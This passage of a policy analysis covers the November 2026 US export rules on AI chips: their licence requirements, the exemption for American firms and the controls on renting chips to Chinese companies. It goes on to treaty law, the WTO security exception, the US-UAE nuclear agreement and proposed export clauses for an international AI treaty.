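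Adding a country is also easier than adding a company to the list of approved buyers in the Emirates, because the Commerce Secretary has to consult both officials to add a company.

### The exemption for American companies

BIS exempted chips going to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, provided the seller reports the transactions. Gayed says the reports are monthly and the first cycle starts on 1 December 2026. The table shows the effect on three companies that each want 5,000 H100s for a data centre in Malaysia.

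| Buyer | End of 2024 | Diffusion Rule as written | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company | No licence | Licence, within Malaysia's cap | Licence |
| Japanese company | No licence | Licence within Malaysia's cap, or universal validated status | Licence |
| American company | No licence | Licence within Malaysia's cap, or universal validated status | No licence, but monthly reports by the seller |

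The Japanese company has lost the most relative to its American competitor. In January 2025, BIS treated first-tier companies almost the same as American ones when they built in middle-tier countries. It now treats them differently in five of the markets where they compete for customers.

A security argument for the exemption is that an American parent company has staff, assets and executives within reach of US courts, and BIS can demand its records without asking another government. But BIS trusted Japan's export controls enough in 2025 to put Japan in the first tier, and the same argument would justify at least a lighter procedure for Japanese firms. Gayed, who approves of the exemption, sees it as a deliberate advantage for American companies over foreign rivals.

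BIS also requires less of American companies than it did in 2025. Under the exemption, an American cloud company operating in Malaysia faces neither the 7% limit nor the security conditions that came with universal status.

The Brazilian company that wanted a site with 100,000 H100s no longer faces a national cap of 50,000, but it needs a licence for all of them, and BIS could refuse. An American company could build the same site next door without one. The owner of the land and the power station might prefer to rent to the American company. That would bring the computing power to Brazil but leave a foreign company in charge of it.

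Small buyers in the five countries are worse off than they would have been under the Diffusion Rule. BIS has deleted the exception for small orders, so a Brazilian university's supplier may now need a licence for a single server.

The list also affects companies that design chips. A factory must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless the customer or the factory can show otherwise. BIS has reduced the ways to show this for designers in places that need a licence for AI chips. This could make it harder for a start-up in Singapore to have an advanced chip made in Taiwan, even if the chip isn't meant for data centres.

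### Renting chips to Chinese companies

Until November 2026 a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could usually rent them. BIS concluded in January 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Wiley thinks the new rule narrows that position considerably without abandoning it.

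BIS did this by controlling the chips rather than the rental service. Under the new section 744.24, a seller needs a licence to ship advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS will decide applications case by case.

The requirement can also arise after the sale. Suppose a Malaysian company bought 2,000 H100s in 2024, when it needed no licence, and has rented them to local customers since. In 2027 a company from Beijing asks for 1,000 of them. The Malaysian company would need a US licence to agree, although it never promised BIS anything. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the chips' current holder had no part in the original purchase.

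The threshold for "significant" is an aggregate TPP of 12 million:

12,000,000 TPP ÷ 15,824 TPP per H100 ≈ 760 H100s

That is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let one middle-tier buyer order each year without a licence. A customer would reach the lower amount with about 200 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, at about 59,900 TPP each.

BIS set the threshold far below what a developer needs to train a leading model from scratch. Running at 40% of their peak speed, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the old threshold for controlling a model's weights:

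10^26 ÷ (760 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 3.3 × 10^8 seconds

But BIS also wants to stop Chinese companies from running advanced models on American chips for military or intelligence purposes, and running a model takes much less computing power than training one.

BIS counts a customer's chips across "linked data centers" together, so a provider cannot avoid the threshold by splitting them between such sites. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a provider with linked sites in Singapore and Johor rented a Chinese company 400 H100s at each, the total would be about 12.7 million TPP and the provider would need a licence.

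A customer could still try renting 700 H100s from each of 20 unconnected providers, 14,000 in all. The chips would be poorly suited to training one large model because they could not exchange data quickly, but they could run models that answer users' questions. If the customer connected the sites itself, BIS might argue that they had become linked. But BIS would first have to discover the arrangement, and each provider would see only its own share.

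BIS's introduction to the rule also leaves some doubt about whether to add different customers' computing power together. It refers to computing power for "companies" in one place and for "an entity" in another. The difference would matter to a data centre that rented 500 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese firms.

BIS also restricted the exemption that US export rules often give to foreign products with a small share of American content. Morrison Foerster says companies cannot rely on it here if they know about the barred use. For example, a Thai manufacturer that knew of such a use could not avoid the control by building an American chip into a Thai server.

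### Existing customers and the exemption for recommendations

Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Gayed puts the deadline at 17 February 2027. Data centres that miss it may "face future export restrictions". BIS requires them to have the licence by then, not just to have applied for it, so an operator could apply promptly and still miss the deadline if officials were slow.

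The law firm Morrison Foerster says that some of the claims the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) makes about the legality of earlier deployments are contestable. An operator that rented chips to a Chinese company in 2025 had good reason to think this was allowed, since BIS had twice said that remote access was not an export. BIS's May 2026 guidance had also let "bona fide operators" keep using their chips, but it concerned how they had obtained the chips, while the November rule concerns whom they serve.

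BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose videos for users of a social network or products for shoppers, because it reasoned that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption spares much ordinary business, but it depends on what a customer does with the chips, which is the hardest thing to check from outside. H100s that rank videos can be used to train a language model later the same day. A provider would need contracts, usage records or some technical limit to be confident that its customer had not switched.

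As BIS describes it, the exemption applies only to the data-centre control. If the Pecém project served TikTok's recommendations, its operator might not need permission for that use, but a seller would still need a licence to send chips to Brazil unless the buyer was American.

BIS calls the control "a logical extension" of the older restriction on sales to Chinese subsidiaries. This is largely right, because a company can train the same model on rented chips as on its own. Renting is somewhat less dangerous for the exporter, since a provider can cut off a customer but BIS cannot take back a chip once it is sold. This may be why BIS chose case-by-case review for rentals, even though it had been applying a presumption of denial to sales to those subsidiaries.

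### What it means to "tolerate evasion"

The new licence requirements apply to companies. In the summary of the rule, the Commerce Department also warned governments that it would monitor "countries that tolerate evasion" and consider consequences such as import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the US export control system. People and companies involved could be put on the Entity List or temporarily barred from receiving exports.

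The warning does not impose a legal duty on any state. BIS did not order governments to pass a law, inspect data centres or share information, and it said only that it would "consider" acting against those that tolerated evasion. But a government that wants to keep its access to chips has a strong reason to treat the warning as a duty. To do that, it needs to know what would satisfy the United States.

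BIS did not define "tolerate" in its summary. Suppose a data centre in Thailand secretly rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese developer without a US licence. On the strictest reading, Thailand has tolerated evasion because it happened on Thai territory, even if no official knew. On a more natural reading, officials would have to know about it and do nothing. BIS might also expect governments to look for evasion, in which case Thailand could count as tolerating it if it had no way to find out who rents large numbers of chips.

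Thailand could never be sure of satisfying the first reading. It could satisfy the second by investigating tips from the United States. To satisfy the third, it might need a register of large data centres and their customers.

Another difficulty is that the law being evaded would be American. Renting computers to a Chinese company may be legal in Thailand, in which case Thai police would have no offence to investigate. The Thai government would have to write the American restriction into its own law or find another offence, such as a false customs declaration. BIS did not say whether it expects Thailand to do either.

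The Commerce Department would also decide whether a country had failed. Its summary mentions no advance notice, right to see the evidence or chance to correct the problem. The department could offer all of these as a matter of diplomacy, but the country could not insist on them.

Some of the possible consequences are broader than others. A licence requirement for chips would mainly affect data centres, and the five countries already face one, although BIS did not accuse them of tolerating anything. A downgrade could also affect other goods, because BIS uses its country groups to decide whether many items need a licence. Import restrictions could hurt furniture makers and farmers who have no connection to AI chips.

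Such broad penalties give governments a reason to act even if they care little about AI. They also make the missing standard a bigger problem, because a cautious government might discourage lawful business with Chinese customers. That could suit BIS, but it would go beyond what the rule requires of companies.

Megaspeed could become an early test of how the United States judges whether a country is tolerating evasion. Liang (2026), in *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, reports that Singapore's investigation was still under way when BIS listed the company. It would be hard to say that Singapore was tolerating evasion while it was investigating. If the investigation ended without charges, the United States would have to decide whether Singapore had been too lenient or had found no crime under its own law.

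BIS listed three companies in Malaysia, but Malaysia acknowledges only two, according to *美列7家實體清單、3家在馬來西亞，馬方只認2家* (2026), from the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞. The one it doesn't acknowledge may be PT Megaspeed International, since "PT" is the usual prefix for an Indonesian limited company. The two sides have to agree that a company is in the country before anyone can judge whether the government tolerates its conduct.

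### Reactions since November

Singapore gave the best-documented response. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports a statement dated 16 November in which a government spokesperson called Singapore "a trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using their association with the country to get round other countries' laws. The government was discussing the details with US authorities. According to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026), two Singaporean ministries also said in a joint statement that they were studying the measure. Singapore did not attack the rule, whereas the Polish and Estonian governments had attacked the tiers.

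Singapore's response was sensible because a government accused of hosting diversion has more to gain from showing that it cooperates than from complaining. Poland, which had objected to its rank among allies, could complain loudly without confirming anyone's suspicions. But Singapore did not promise to enforce the American rule, and its wording left it free to decide what its own law required.

Malaysia's position on the Entity List was about which companies were in the country, and it did not show whether Malaysia accepted the wider licence requirement. In Brazil, the newsletter's objection to the lack of reasons came from journalists, not the government.

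China called the spying claims connected with the Nvidia affair "groundless", according to The Straits Times, but it was not responding to the new licence requirements. The rule affects Chinese companies more directly than the Diffusion Rule did, because renting abroad had been one of their main remaining alternatives after BIS restricted sales.

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule for closing loopholes that China had exploited for years. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he said America's most advanced AI chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". That is true of the newest chips, but under the policy published in the Federal Register in January 2026, BIS will consider allowing sales of the H200 to China.

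Industry's first reactions came largely through its lawyers and investors. Morrison Foerster expects the rule to significantly affect a broad set of businesses and advises them to consider commenting on the 12 million TPP threshold and the way BIS adds up linked sites. It also suggests that providers consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest. Gayed was pleased by the repeal of the caps and presented the whole rule as deregulation. That is mostly accurate for an American cloud company in Malaysia, unless it has large Chinese customers, but the rule adds regulation for a Malaysian cloud company, which in practice needed no licence before November.

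### The tiers of 2025 and the groups of today

BIS repealed the three tiers, but it still treats countries differently, and the old middle tier has split into several groups. Poland and Portugal are again treated the same as Germany and Spain, as they had asked. The Gulf states are under the restored requirement, except for the Emirates, which has special terms. The five listed countries have lost the free access to chips they had in practice after May 2025.

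The table covers the case of a company with no foreign parent that orders 5,000 H100s for a data centre in its own country and will not rent them to barred users. The restored requirement for Country Groups D:1 and D:4 does not apply to members that are also in A:5 or A:6, the lists of closer partners. For China and Macau, the table shows the January 2026 policy, which covers only exports from the United States and, as Baker McKenzie notes, only those that meet strict conditions.

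| Company's country | Tier in 2025 | Diffusion Rule as written | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, Japan and the 16 other first-tier partners | First | No licence, but a signed certificate | No licence |
| Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and others outside the groups below | Middle | Licence, within a national cap | No licence |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Middle | Licence, within a national cap | Licence, no national cap |
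| Country Groups D:1 and D:4, such as Saudi Arabia and Vietnam | Middle | Licence, within a national cap | Licence, no national cap |
| United Arab Emirates | Middle | Licence, within a national cap | No licence for buyers on BIS's list, licence for most others |
| China and Macau | Third | Licence, presumption of denial | Licence, case-by-case review if the exporter meets the conditions |
| Other arms-embargoed countries, such as Russia and Zimbabwe | Third | Licence, presumption of denial | Licence, presumption of denial |

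## Whom an export condition binds, and how that differs from a treaty duty

A Malaysian data-centre company that owns H100s has duties under US law, but Malaysia itself has none, because it never promised anything. If the company rents 1,000 of the chips to a Beijing developer without a licence, BIS can penalise the company and cut off its supply.

The Commerce Department has threatened to downgrade states that tolerate evasion, so the Malaysian government is still under pressure and might respond much as it would to a treaty. The legal difference matters most when the two governments disagree or one of them changes its position.

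### How a state comes to owe a duty

The basic rules are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). The United States signed the convention but never ratified it. It does accept much of the text as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

Article 2 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever it is called. Article 26 makes a treaty binding on "the parties to it", who must perform it in good faith. Under Article 27, a party cannot use its domestic law to justify failing to perform the treaty.

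Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no duties or rights for an outside state without its consent. Suppose the United States, the Netherlands and Japan agreed that every country must register its large data centres. Malaysia would have no duty to do so unless it expressly accepted one in writing, as Article 35 requires. But the three exporters could promise one another to sell chips only to countries that had a register. Malaysia could still refuse to set one up, but it would then go without chips, which is roughly its position under an export condition.

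A treaty can give rights to a country outside it more easily than it can impose duties on one. If the same treaty gave every country with a register the right to buy chips, under Article 36 Malaysia would be presumed to agree. Malaysia could rely on that right without joining, as long as it met the conditions.

Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids a treaty that a state obtained by the threat or use of force in violation of the UN Charter. The article does not mention withholding goods, so a country that signs an AI treaty only because it cannot get chips any other way has probably given valid consent.

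The Diffusion Rule invited assurances from governments. These could have become treaties or remained political promises, depending on what the two sides intended. BIS never published a model text, so nobody can tell which it had in mind. The four-paragraph AI framework of May 2025 between the United States and the Emirates reads more like a statement of intentions than a treaty.

### Six points of comparison

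| | Export condition | Treaty duty |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | BIS needs none from the recipient's government | The state has to agree |
| Reciprocity | BIS promised governments no minimum supply | Each party owes the others whatever the text promises |
| Published criteria | Two general criteria for the first tier, with no country assessments | The parties agree on the wording, though they may keep side letters secret |
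| Review of decisions | A foreign government has no right of appeal | Negotiation, or any court or panel the parties have accepted |
| Penalties | Penalties and loss of supply for companies, and possibly a lower status for the country | After a serious breach, other parties may suspend or end the treaty |
| How it ends | BIS can stop at any time, as it did after 118 days | As the text provides, or when all parties agree |

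A reciprocal treaty can impose unequal duties. Poland could accept ten obligations and the United States only one. If the American obligation were to license exports of 100,000 H100s a year, a later administration could not use new BIS regulations to excuse a refusal. Congress could still pass a law stopping the exports, and American officials would have to follow it, but the United States would then be in breach of the treaty. Poland could suspend its own duties in response, though it could not make Nvidia deliver the chips.

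Portugal could not use the existing US review procedures to challenge its tier. A company can appeal within BIS if the agency refuses it a licence, but it cannot use that procedure to challenge a regulation, and the Export Control Reform Act excludes most ordinary court review. The GAO reviewed the May 2025 announcement only to protect Congress's right to see new rules. A treaty does not automatically give states access to a judge either, since they often agree only to negotiate their disputes.

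An exporter may find treaty penalties harder to use than its own licensing rules. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, one side of a two-party treaty may suspend it if the other commits a material breach, which means improperly repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose. If a treaty has more parties, the others generally have to agree unanimously before they suspend it for the offender. A party that the breach specially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender, and any other party can suspend its own performance if the breach radically changes everyone's position. An exporter that only suspected Malaysia of hiding a data centre might meet none of these conditions, and would then have to rely on a penalty clause in the treaty itself, if there was one.

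Leaving a treaty also takes longer. If a treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties forbids withdrawal unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. Even then, the departing state must give at least 12 months' notice.

### Objections to American rules abroad

A government's objection to US export controls rests on the limits that customary international law sets on each state's authority. Article 34 does not help, because it concerns treaties and the controls are national law. Under the customary limits, states mainly regulate what happens on their own territory and what their own citizens and companies do elsewhere. If a Malaysian company sells a server from Taiwan to another Malaysian company in Johor, the United States has neither basis for regulating the sale. BIS may still require a licence under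 the foreign direct product rule.

In 1982, the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment based on American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community protested that the controls violated international law, and Britain and France ordered companies to honour their contracts. Companies faced opposite orders from two governments until the United States lifted the controls that November. The same could happen to a Malaysian cloud provider if Malaysia prohibited it from refusing customers based on nationality.

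The American answer is partly that the controls attach to goods that depend on US technology, so a company that wants the technology accepts the conditions that come with it. It is also that states may protect themselves against threats from abroad. In the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security cites weapons development, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation as possible uses of rented computing power. Finally, US officials can enforce the rule by refusing further supplies, without having to arrest anyone in Johor.

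The argument that buyers have accepted the conditions is weak for chips they bought before a licence was required. It is also weak because nearly every advanced chip depends on American tools, which leaves buyers little choice but to accept. The argument that a state may refuse to supply chips is stronger, since general international law gives no country a right to buy American chips. But trade treaties limit how far a state may stop its companies from selling.

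### A country cap under trade law

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) is the main treaty on trade in goods among members of the World Trade Organization (WTO). With some exceptions, its Article XI prohibits members from restricting exports to one another by quotas, licences or similar measures. The Diffusion Rule's country cap was a quota, and BIS would have applied it through licences.

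GATT also requires members to extend trade advantages to all other members and to apply quotas without discriminating between them. The tiers capped Portugal but not Spain, so on its face the cap broke GATT's ordinary rules. The United States could dispute this for chips shipped straight from Taiwan to Portugal, since those are not exports from its own territory. GATT also does not apply to renting computing power, a service covered by a separate agreement.

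The main American defence would be the security exception in Article XXI. Under the standard wording, given in the Jean Monnet Program's *Security Exceptions* (2025), a member may take "any action which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests. The action must relate to nuclear materials, to arms and other goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment, or to a "time of war or other emergency in international relations".

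How much protection this gives depends on who decides whether one of those situations exists. A WTO panel first ruled on that question in April 2019, in a case Ukraine brought against Russia. Russia had stopped Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory by road and rail on their way to Kazakhstan and other countries. Ukraine relied mainly on the right of transit but also cited Article XI, according to Baker McKenzie (2019). HSF Kramer's *Landmark ruling on the WTO national security exception* (2019) reports that Russia replied that the exception was totally "self-judging" and that the panel could therefore only note that Russia had invoked it.

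The panel rejected Russian and US arguments and held that it could review the use of the exception, according to Allen & Overy's *WTO issues ruling on Russian sanctions on Ukraine*. In the panel's reading, a member largely decides for itself what its security requires, but a panel decides whether there is an emergency. The member must also state its security interests in good faith, and the measure must have at least a plausible connection with them. Russia met this test because of its conflict with Ukraine, and the panel did not find it in breach.

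Later panels used much the same approach and were less favourable to the governments invoking security:

- **Saudi Arabia, 2020.** In a dispute with Qatar over broadcasting piracy, a panel applied the matching exception in the WTO's intellectual property agreement. It accepted Saudi measures that kept a Qatari broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers, because the two countries had broken off relations. It found no plausible security reason for failing to prosecute the pirates.
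- **US metal tariffs, 2022.** Panels rejected the claim that world overcapacity in steel and aluminium was an emergency in international relations.
- **Goods from Hong Kong, 2022.** The United States required labels that gave their origin as China. A panel found that tensions over Hong Kong were not serious enough to count as an emergency.

The United States maintains that the exception is self-judging. It appealed the 2022 decisions to an Appellate Body that had lacked enough members to hear cases since December 2019, so the decisions did not take effect.

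Under the panels' approach, refusing chips to the Chinese military would be fairly easy to defend, because the exception covers goods for a military establishment. (China requested WTO consultations on the US chip controls in December 2022.) A licence requirement for Malaysia is plausibly connected to the same concern, given the smuggling cases there. The cap on Portugal would be much harder to justify. BIS could argue that fewer chips abroad means fewer for China to obtain, but an ordinary data centre in Lisbon does not supply an army. The United States would probably have had to show that its relations with China in January 2025 amounted to an emergency, which the Hong Kong decision makes difficult, and BIS's willingness a year later to consider allowing H200 sales to China would not have helped its case.

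BIS also defended the cap as a way to give the world time to prepare for more capable models. This reason may justify an AI treaty, but it does not fit the listed situations well unless the danger is already an emergency.

So a country like Portugal would have had a reasonable case but little prospect of a remedy. The United States could have appealed a loss in the same way, and it abandoned the cap long before a panel could have issued a report.

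### When the Emirates signed a supplier's terms

Nuclear trade shows how a supplier's conditions can become treaty duties. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, requires the United States to conclude an agreement with a country before American companies can export reactors or nuclear fuel to it. Congress listed nine conditions for these agreements. Among them, a country without nuclear weapons must keep all its peaceful nuclear activities under international inspection. It must not use American supplies for any military purpose, and it needs US consent before it enriches or reprocesses them. Both processes can produce material for bombs as well as reactor fuel.

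The president can leave out a condition if including it would seriously harm US non-proliferation aims or endanger security, but the agreement then takes effect only if Congress votes for it. An agreement with all the conditions can take effect after a review of 90 days in session unless Congress passes a law against it.

The other government has little influence over the statutory conditions, but it has to sign. The United States and the Emirates first signed an agreement on 15 January 2009, five days before President Obama took office. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States* (2009), they then reopened it, mainly to add a ban on enrichment and reprocessing in the Emirates. They signed the new version on 21 May. The United States had tightened its terms after a change of administration, as BIS might, but it needed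 a second Emirati signature to do so.

The Emirates renounced enrichment as a matter of policy in 2008. Article 7 of their nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States then made this a legal duty, the first in any such US agreement. This went beyond Section 123, which only requires American consent for enriching material covered by the agreement. *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard* (Menton, 2026) reports that only two of the 26 agreements in force, those with the Emirates and Taiwan, meet this "gold standard".

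The Emirates received promises in return. The table compares them with the chip rule that BIS wrote for the same country 17 years later.

| | Nuclear agreement, 2009 | Chip rule, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Both governments signed | BIS amended its own regulations |
| Duration | 30 years | Until BIS changes it; G42's approval expires in April 2027 |
| Changes | Both governments must agree | BIS decides |
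| Supply | The US must "endeavor" to ensure reliable fuel | No promise |
| Use of leverage | The US will not withhold consent for commercial advantage | G42 must become a US company to keep its place |
| Breach | The US can end cooperation, but should normally allow time to correct an accidental violation | No published right to correct a problem |
| Better terms for a neighbour | The US must provide details and discuss an amendment | No promise |

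The agreement still favours the supplier. After a material violation, the United States may end the agreement with 90 days' notice and may demand the return of equipment and fuel, though it must pay fair market value for them. If the governments disagree about whether there was a violation, they have agreed only to negotiate or use another peaceful method they both accept. The enrichment ban would continue after the agreement ended, for as long as usable American material or equipment remained in the country.

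### The clause on better terms

The Emirates worried about giving up enrichment because a neighbour might later get the same reactors without doing so. An annex to the agreement therefore provides that its terms "shall be no less favorable" than those for any other Middle Eastern state without nuclear weapons. If another such state gets better terms, the Emirates can ask for details and for talks about restoring equality.

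A US agreement with Saudi Arabia, which the administration sent to Congress on 24 August 2026, now tests this clause. According to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026), the agreement opens a path to enriching uranium up to 20% and does not require the Additional Protocol, which gives international inspectors wider access. The Emirates had to bring that protocol into force before the United States would license any exports.

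FDD's *Trump Throws Cold Water on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) describes the Emirates as having the right to revisit its agreement. Any amendment needs American consent, however, so the Emirates cannot claim the Saudi terms or start enriching on its own. The United States must provide details of another country's terms only as far as its laws and its agreements with that country allow, and the Saudi agreement comes with two confidential letters. Still, the Emirates can cite a written promise, while Poland could only complain about its tier because the United States had never promised to treat it like Germany.

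The signed agreement gives Saudi Arabia the better legal argument against added conditions, but the United States still controls the exports. The day after the agreement became public, President Trump added a condition that Saudi Arabia join the Abraham Accords by normalising relations with Israel. FDD reports that a Saudi official replied, "It was signed. So nothing to renegotiate." The condition is not in the text, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), and AGSI expects the agreement to enter into force in December 2026. But White House officials insist that cooperation will go ahead only if Saudi Arabia meets the condition.

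### Why chips are a harder case

The United Arab Emirates had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted international inspections before it negotiated its 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States. That agreement added to duties that nearly every country already had. There is no comparable AI treaty, so an agreement on chips would have to define the forbidden uses and find someone to inspect for them.

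Inspectors can also count and measure nuclear material and recognise the types of facility that Article 7 bans, but they could not recognise a forbidden use of chips as easily. The power to demand goods back is also worth less for chips. Returning a reactor's fuel stops the reactor, but a buyer that returned 50,000 H100s could keep copies of every model it had trained on them.

A supplier has a different kind of hold on a chip buyer than on a reactor buyer. A reactor needs fuel for decades, so the Emirates had good reason to want a 30-year promise. Chips keep working without further deliveries, but an owner that wants to stay competitive needs new ones every few years. In a chip agreement, the supplier would therefore have to promise access to later generations of chips, and neither side can know when it signs how powerful or dangerous those will be.

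The United States also has less reason to make such promises for chips than for nuclear exports. Menton points out that China and Russia dominate the nuclear export market, so a country that dislikes American terms can buy from them instead. Buyers of the most advanced chips have had no comparable alternative, which lets the United States impose conditions without offering much in return.

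## Ways to write exporter-set duties into an AI treaty

Suppose Brazil joins an AI treaty, accepts international inspectors and wants to install 200,000 H100 equivalents. That is four times the cap that the Diffusion Rule set for each middle-tier country, and under the November 2026 rule a Brazilian buyer needs a US licence for every chip. Brazil's chances of getting the chips would depend on the treaty's export clauses. The parties could leave exports out of the treaty, each promise to control exports by its own criteria, agree on common criteria, or let an international body decide.

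### A treaty with no export clause

The parties might agree on safety duties, such as testing advanced models and reporting large training runs, and leave chip exports to the supplying governments. The United States and China could sign such a treaty without first settling their dispute over chips, which is probably the best reason to choose it. Suppliers could also react quickly to new smuggling routes. BIS brought in its November 2026 licence requirements within three days, while amending a treaty can take years. A supplier could also refuse a buyer based on secret intelligence without disclosing it.

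BIS would decide on chip exports to Brazil based on American security and foreign policy. Inspections might help, since BIS listed Brazil because of diversion, but BIS could ignore them. A new administration could drop the licence requirement, add a cap or, as Washington did in the Gulf, ask for investment as well as security.

A supplier acting alone may also set conditions that a buyer cannot meet through good conduct alone. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) advised the US government to keep building secure data centres with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to ensure that they "do not overtake the United States' lead in AI compute". A data centre with perfect security could still fail that test if it were too large.

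### A duty to control exports

Suppliers could instead promise one another to require licenses for exports of advanced chips, while each decides whom to approve. Western governments worked this way during the Cold War through COCOM, a committee that coordinated their controls on sales to the Communist bloc.

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) suggests that an agreement among the United States and its democratic allies could start out much like COCOM. Members would commit to regulating the most capable AI systems at home, sharing the benefits of safe systems with other countries, and stopping non-members from undercutting these rules, partly through controls on chips and cloud computing. Most states willing to accept all three commitments could join. Each supplier would have wide discretion at first, though members might later add procedures to restrain the more powerful among them.

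O'Keefe wants recipient states to help decide what they receive. The options include subsidised access to finished models, help adapting them to local needs, computing power reserved for running them, and cash, but not a right to buy chips. O'Keefe worries that a country could take shared chips and model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them. Brazil, for example, might therefore be offered computing time in someone else's data centre even if it wanted its own.

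Under a common duty, one supplier cannot profit from another's caution. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) describes a "no undercut" policy in existing export control regimes, which keeps non-members from shopping around for a willing seller. But such a policy could leave Brazil worse off than a treaty with no export clause. BIS would still judge the application by its own criteria, and if it refused, other members would be expected not to make the sale.

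A new US administration could tighten its criteria as much as it liked without breaking the treaty. It could not stop controlling exports, because it would owe other suppliers, such as Japan and the Netherlands, a duty to maintain controls. The treaty would not protect importers such as Brazil from stricter US criteria.

### Fixed criteria and an appeal

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes moving more of the decision into an international agreement. A council under the G7, the OECD or the United Nations would define which chips need approval, sort buyers into classes and coordinate updates as chips improve. The classes would determine who could receive chips and how many. National agencies would still issue the licences, after reviewing the chip, the buyer, the intended use and the number requested. They could later use reports,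 inspections and identifiers built into the chips to check where the chips had gone.

The proposal is meant to let governments halt dangerous training runs, so its quotas limit supply without guaranteeing a minimum. Its export control plan includes no appeal for buyers that an agency refuses and no set route into a better class. Lithuania and Portugal had neither in 2025, when they could not find out why they were outside the first tier.

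The parties to a treaty might agree, for example, that a country qualifies to import up to 250,000 H100 equivalents over three years if it keeps a register of large data centres, admits inspectors, punishes diversion and has no unresolved smuggling case. The supplier would have 60 days to decide whether the country qualifies and would have to name any criterion it had failed. The country could then correct the problem and reapply, or appeal to a panel.

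BIS would still handle Brazil's application, but it could refuse only on grounds in the agreed list. The same list would apply under a new administration. If that administration refused a qualified buyer anyway, the panel could find the United States in breach and Brazil could suspend inspections in response, but Brazil still would not have its chips.

Suppliers would probably object that they cannot show a panel their intelligence. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, faced a similar problem after secret sites were discovered in Iraq in the 1990s. According to Trager and colleagues, the agency began to consider intelligence from governments but kept its own ability to check that intelligence. It let only a few staff see the material and had them sign non-disclosure agreements. Governments could also brief its director privately. An appeal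 panel could use the same arrangements, though a supplier might still rather lose an appeal than reveal a source.

Fixed criteria also become outdated. Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend that experts regularly revise the computing thresholds, because better algorithms let developers build equally capable models with fewer operations. Brazil would want some protection from these revisions, because a power station takes years to build. If a council could halve the quota every year, Brazil would be little better off than it was under BIS.

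### An international body that decides

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, much as aviation and shipping bodies check how well governments supervise airlines and ships. To be certified, a country would have to write the organisation's standards into law and show that it could enforce them. The standards might require licences for companies that train models using more than about 10^24 operations and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data-centre operators would have to account for their chips and turn away unlicensed AI developers.

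Brazil could ask the organisation to monitor Brazilian companies, so it would not need to build a complete regulator first. Brazilian courts and agencies would still impose any penalties. This would suit a government that accepts inspection but lacks specialists.

However, certification would not guarantee that Brazil got its chips. Trager and colleagues treat it as necessary but not sufficient for exports, because governments already restrict chips for other reasons. The organisation could not require a sale that BIS opposed, although participating suppliers would refuse uncertified countries even if BIS wanted to allow the sale.

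Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" based on Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which bars members from exporting nuclear material to countries outside IAEA safeguards. Suppliers would withhold large numbers of the best chips from any state that an international AI agency had not found compliant. Compliant states could buy as many as they wanted, and states that failed could make changes and be reassessed. This comes closer to what Brazil wants, but it would let suppliers sell without requiring them to. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a related option, in which members share a list of controlled countries and exporters in effect need a licence from an international authority.

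The most detailed export clauses are in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A technical body would have to approve every transfer of AI chips, including transfers within a country, and would need 14 days' notice. The body would presume approval for members and denial for everyone else. Transfers of chipmaking equipment would need the agreement of an executive council, because a country could join, build factories and then leave, still able to make chips for years.

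The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. Brazil's order would start with a presumption in its favour, but either government could block it, so a new US administration could stop the shipment without breaking the agreement.

Brazil would also face strict limits on using the chips. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations, which the planned site could reach in an afternoon at 40% of its peak speed:

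10^24 ÷ (200,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 12,600 seconds, or 3.5 hours

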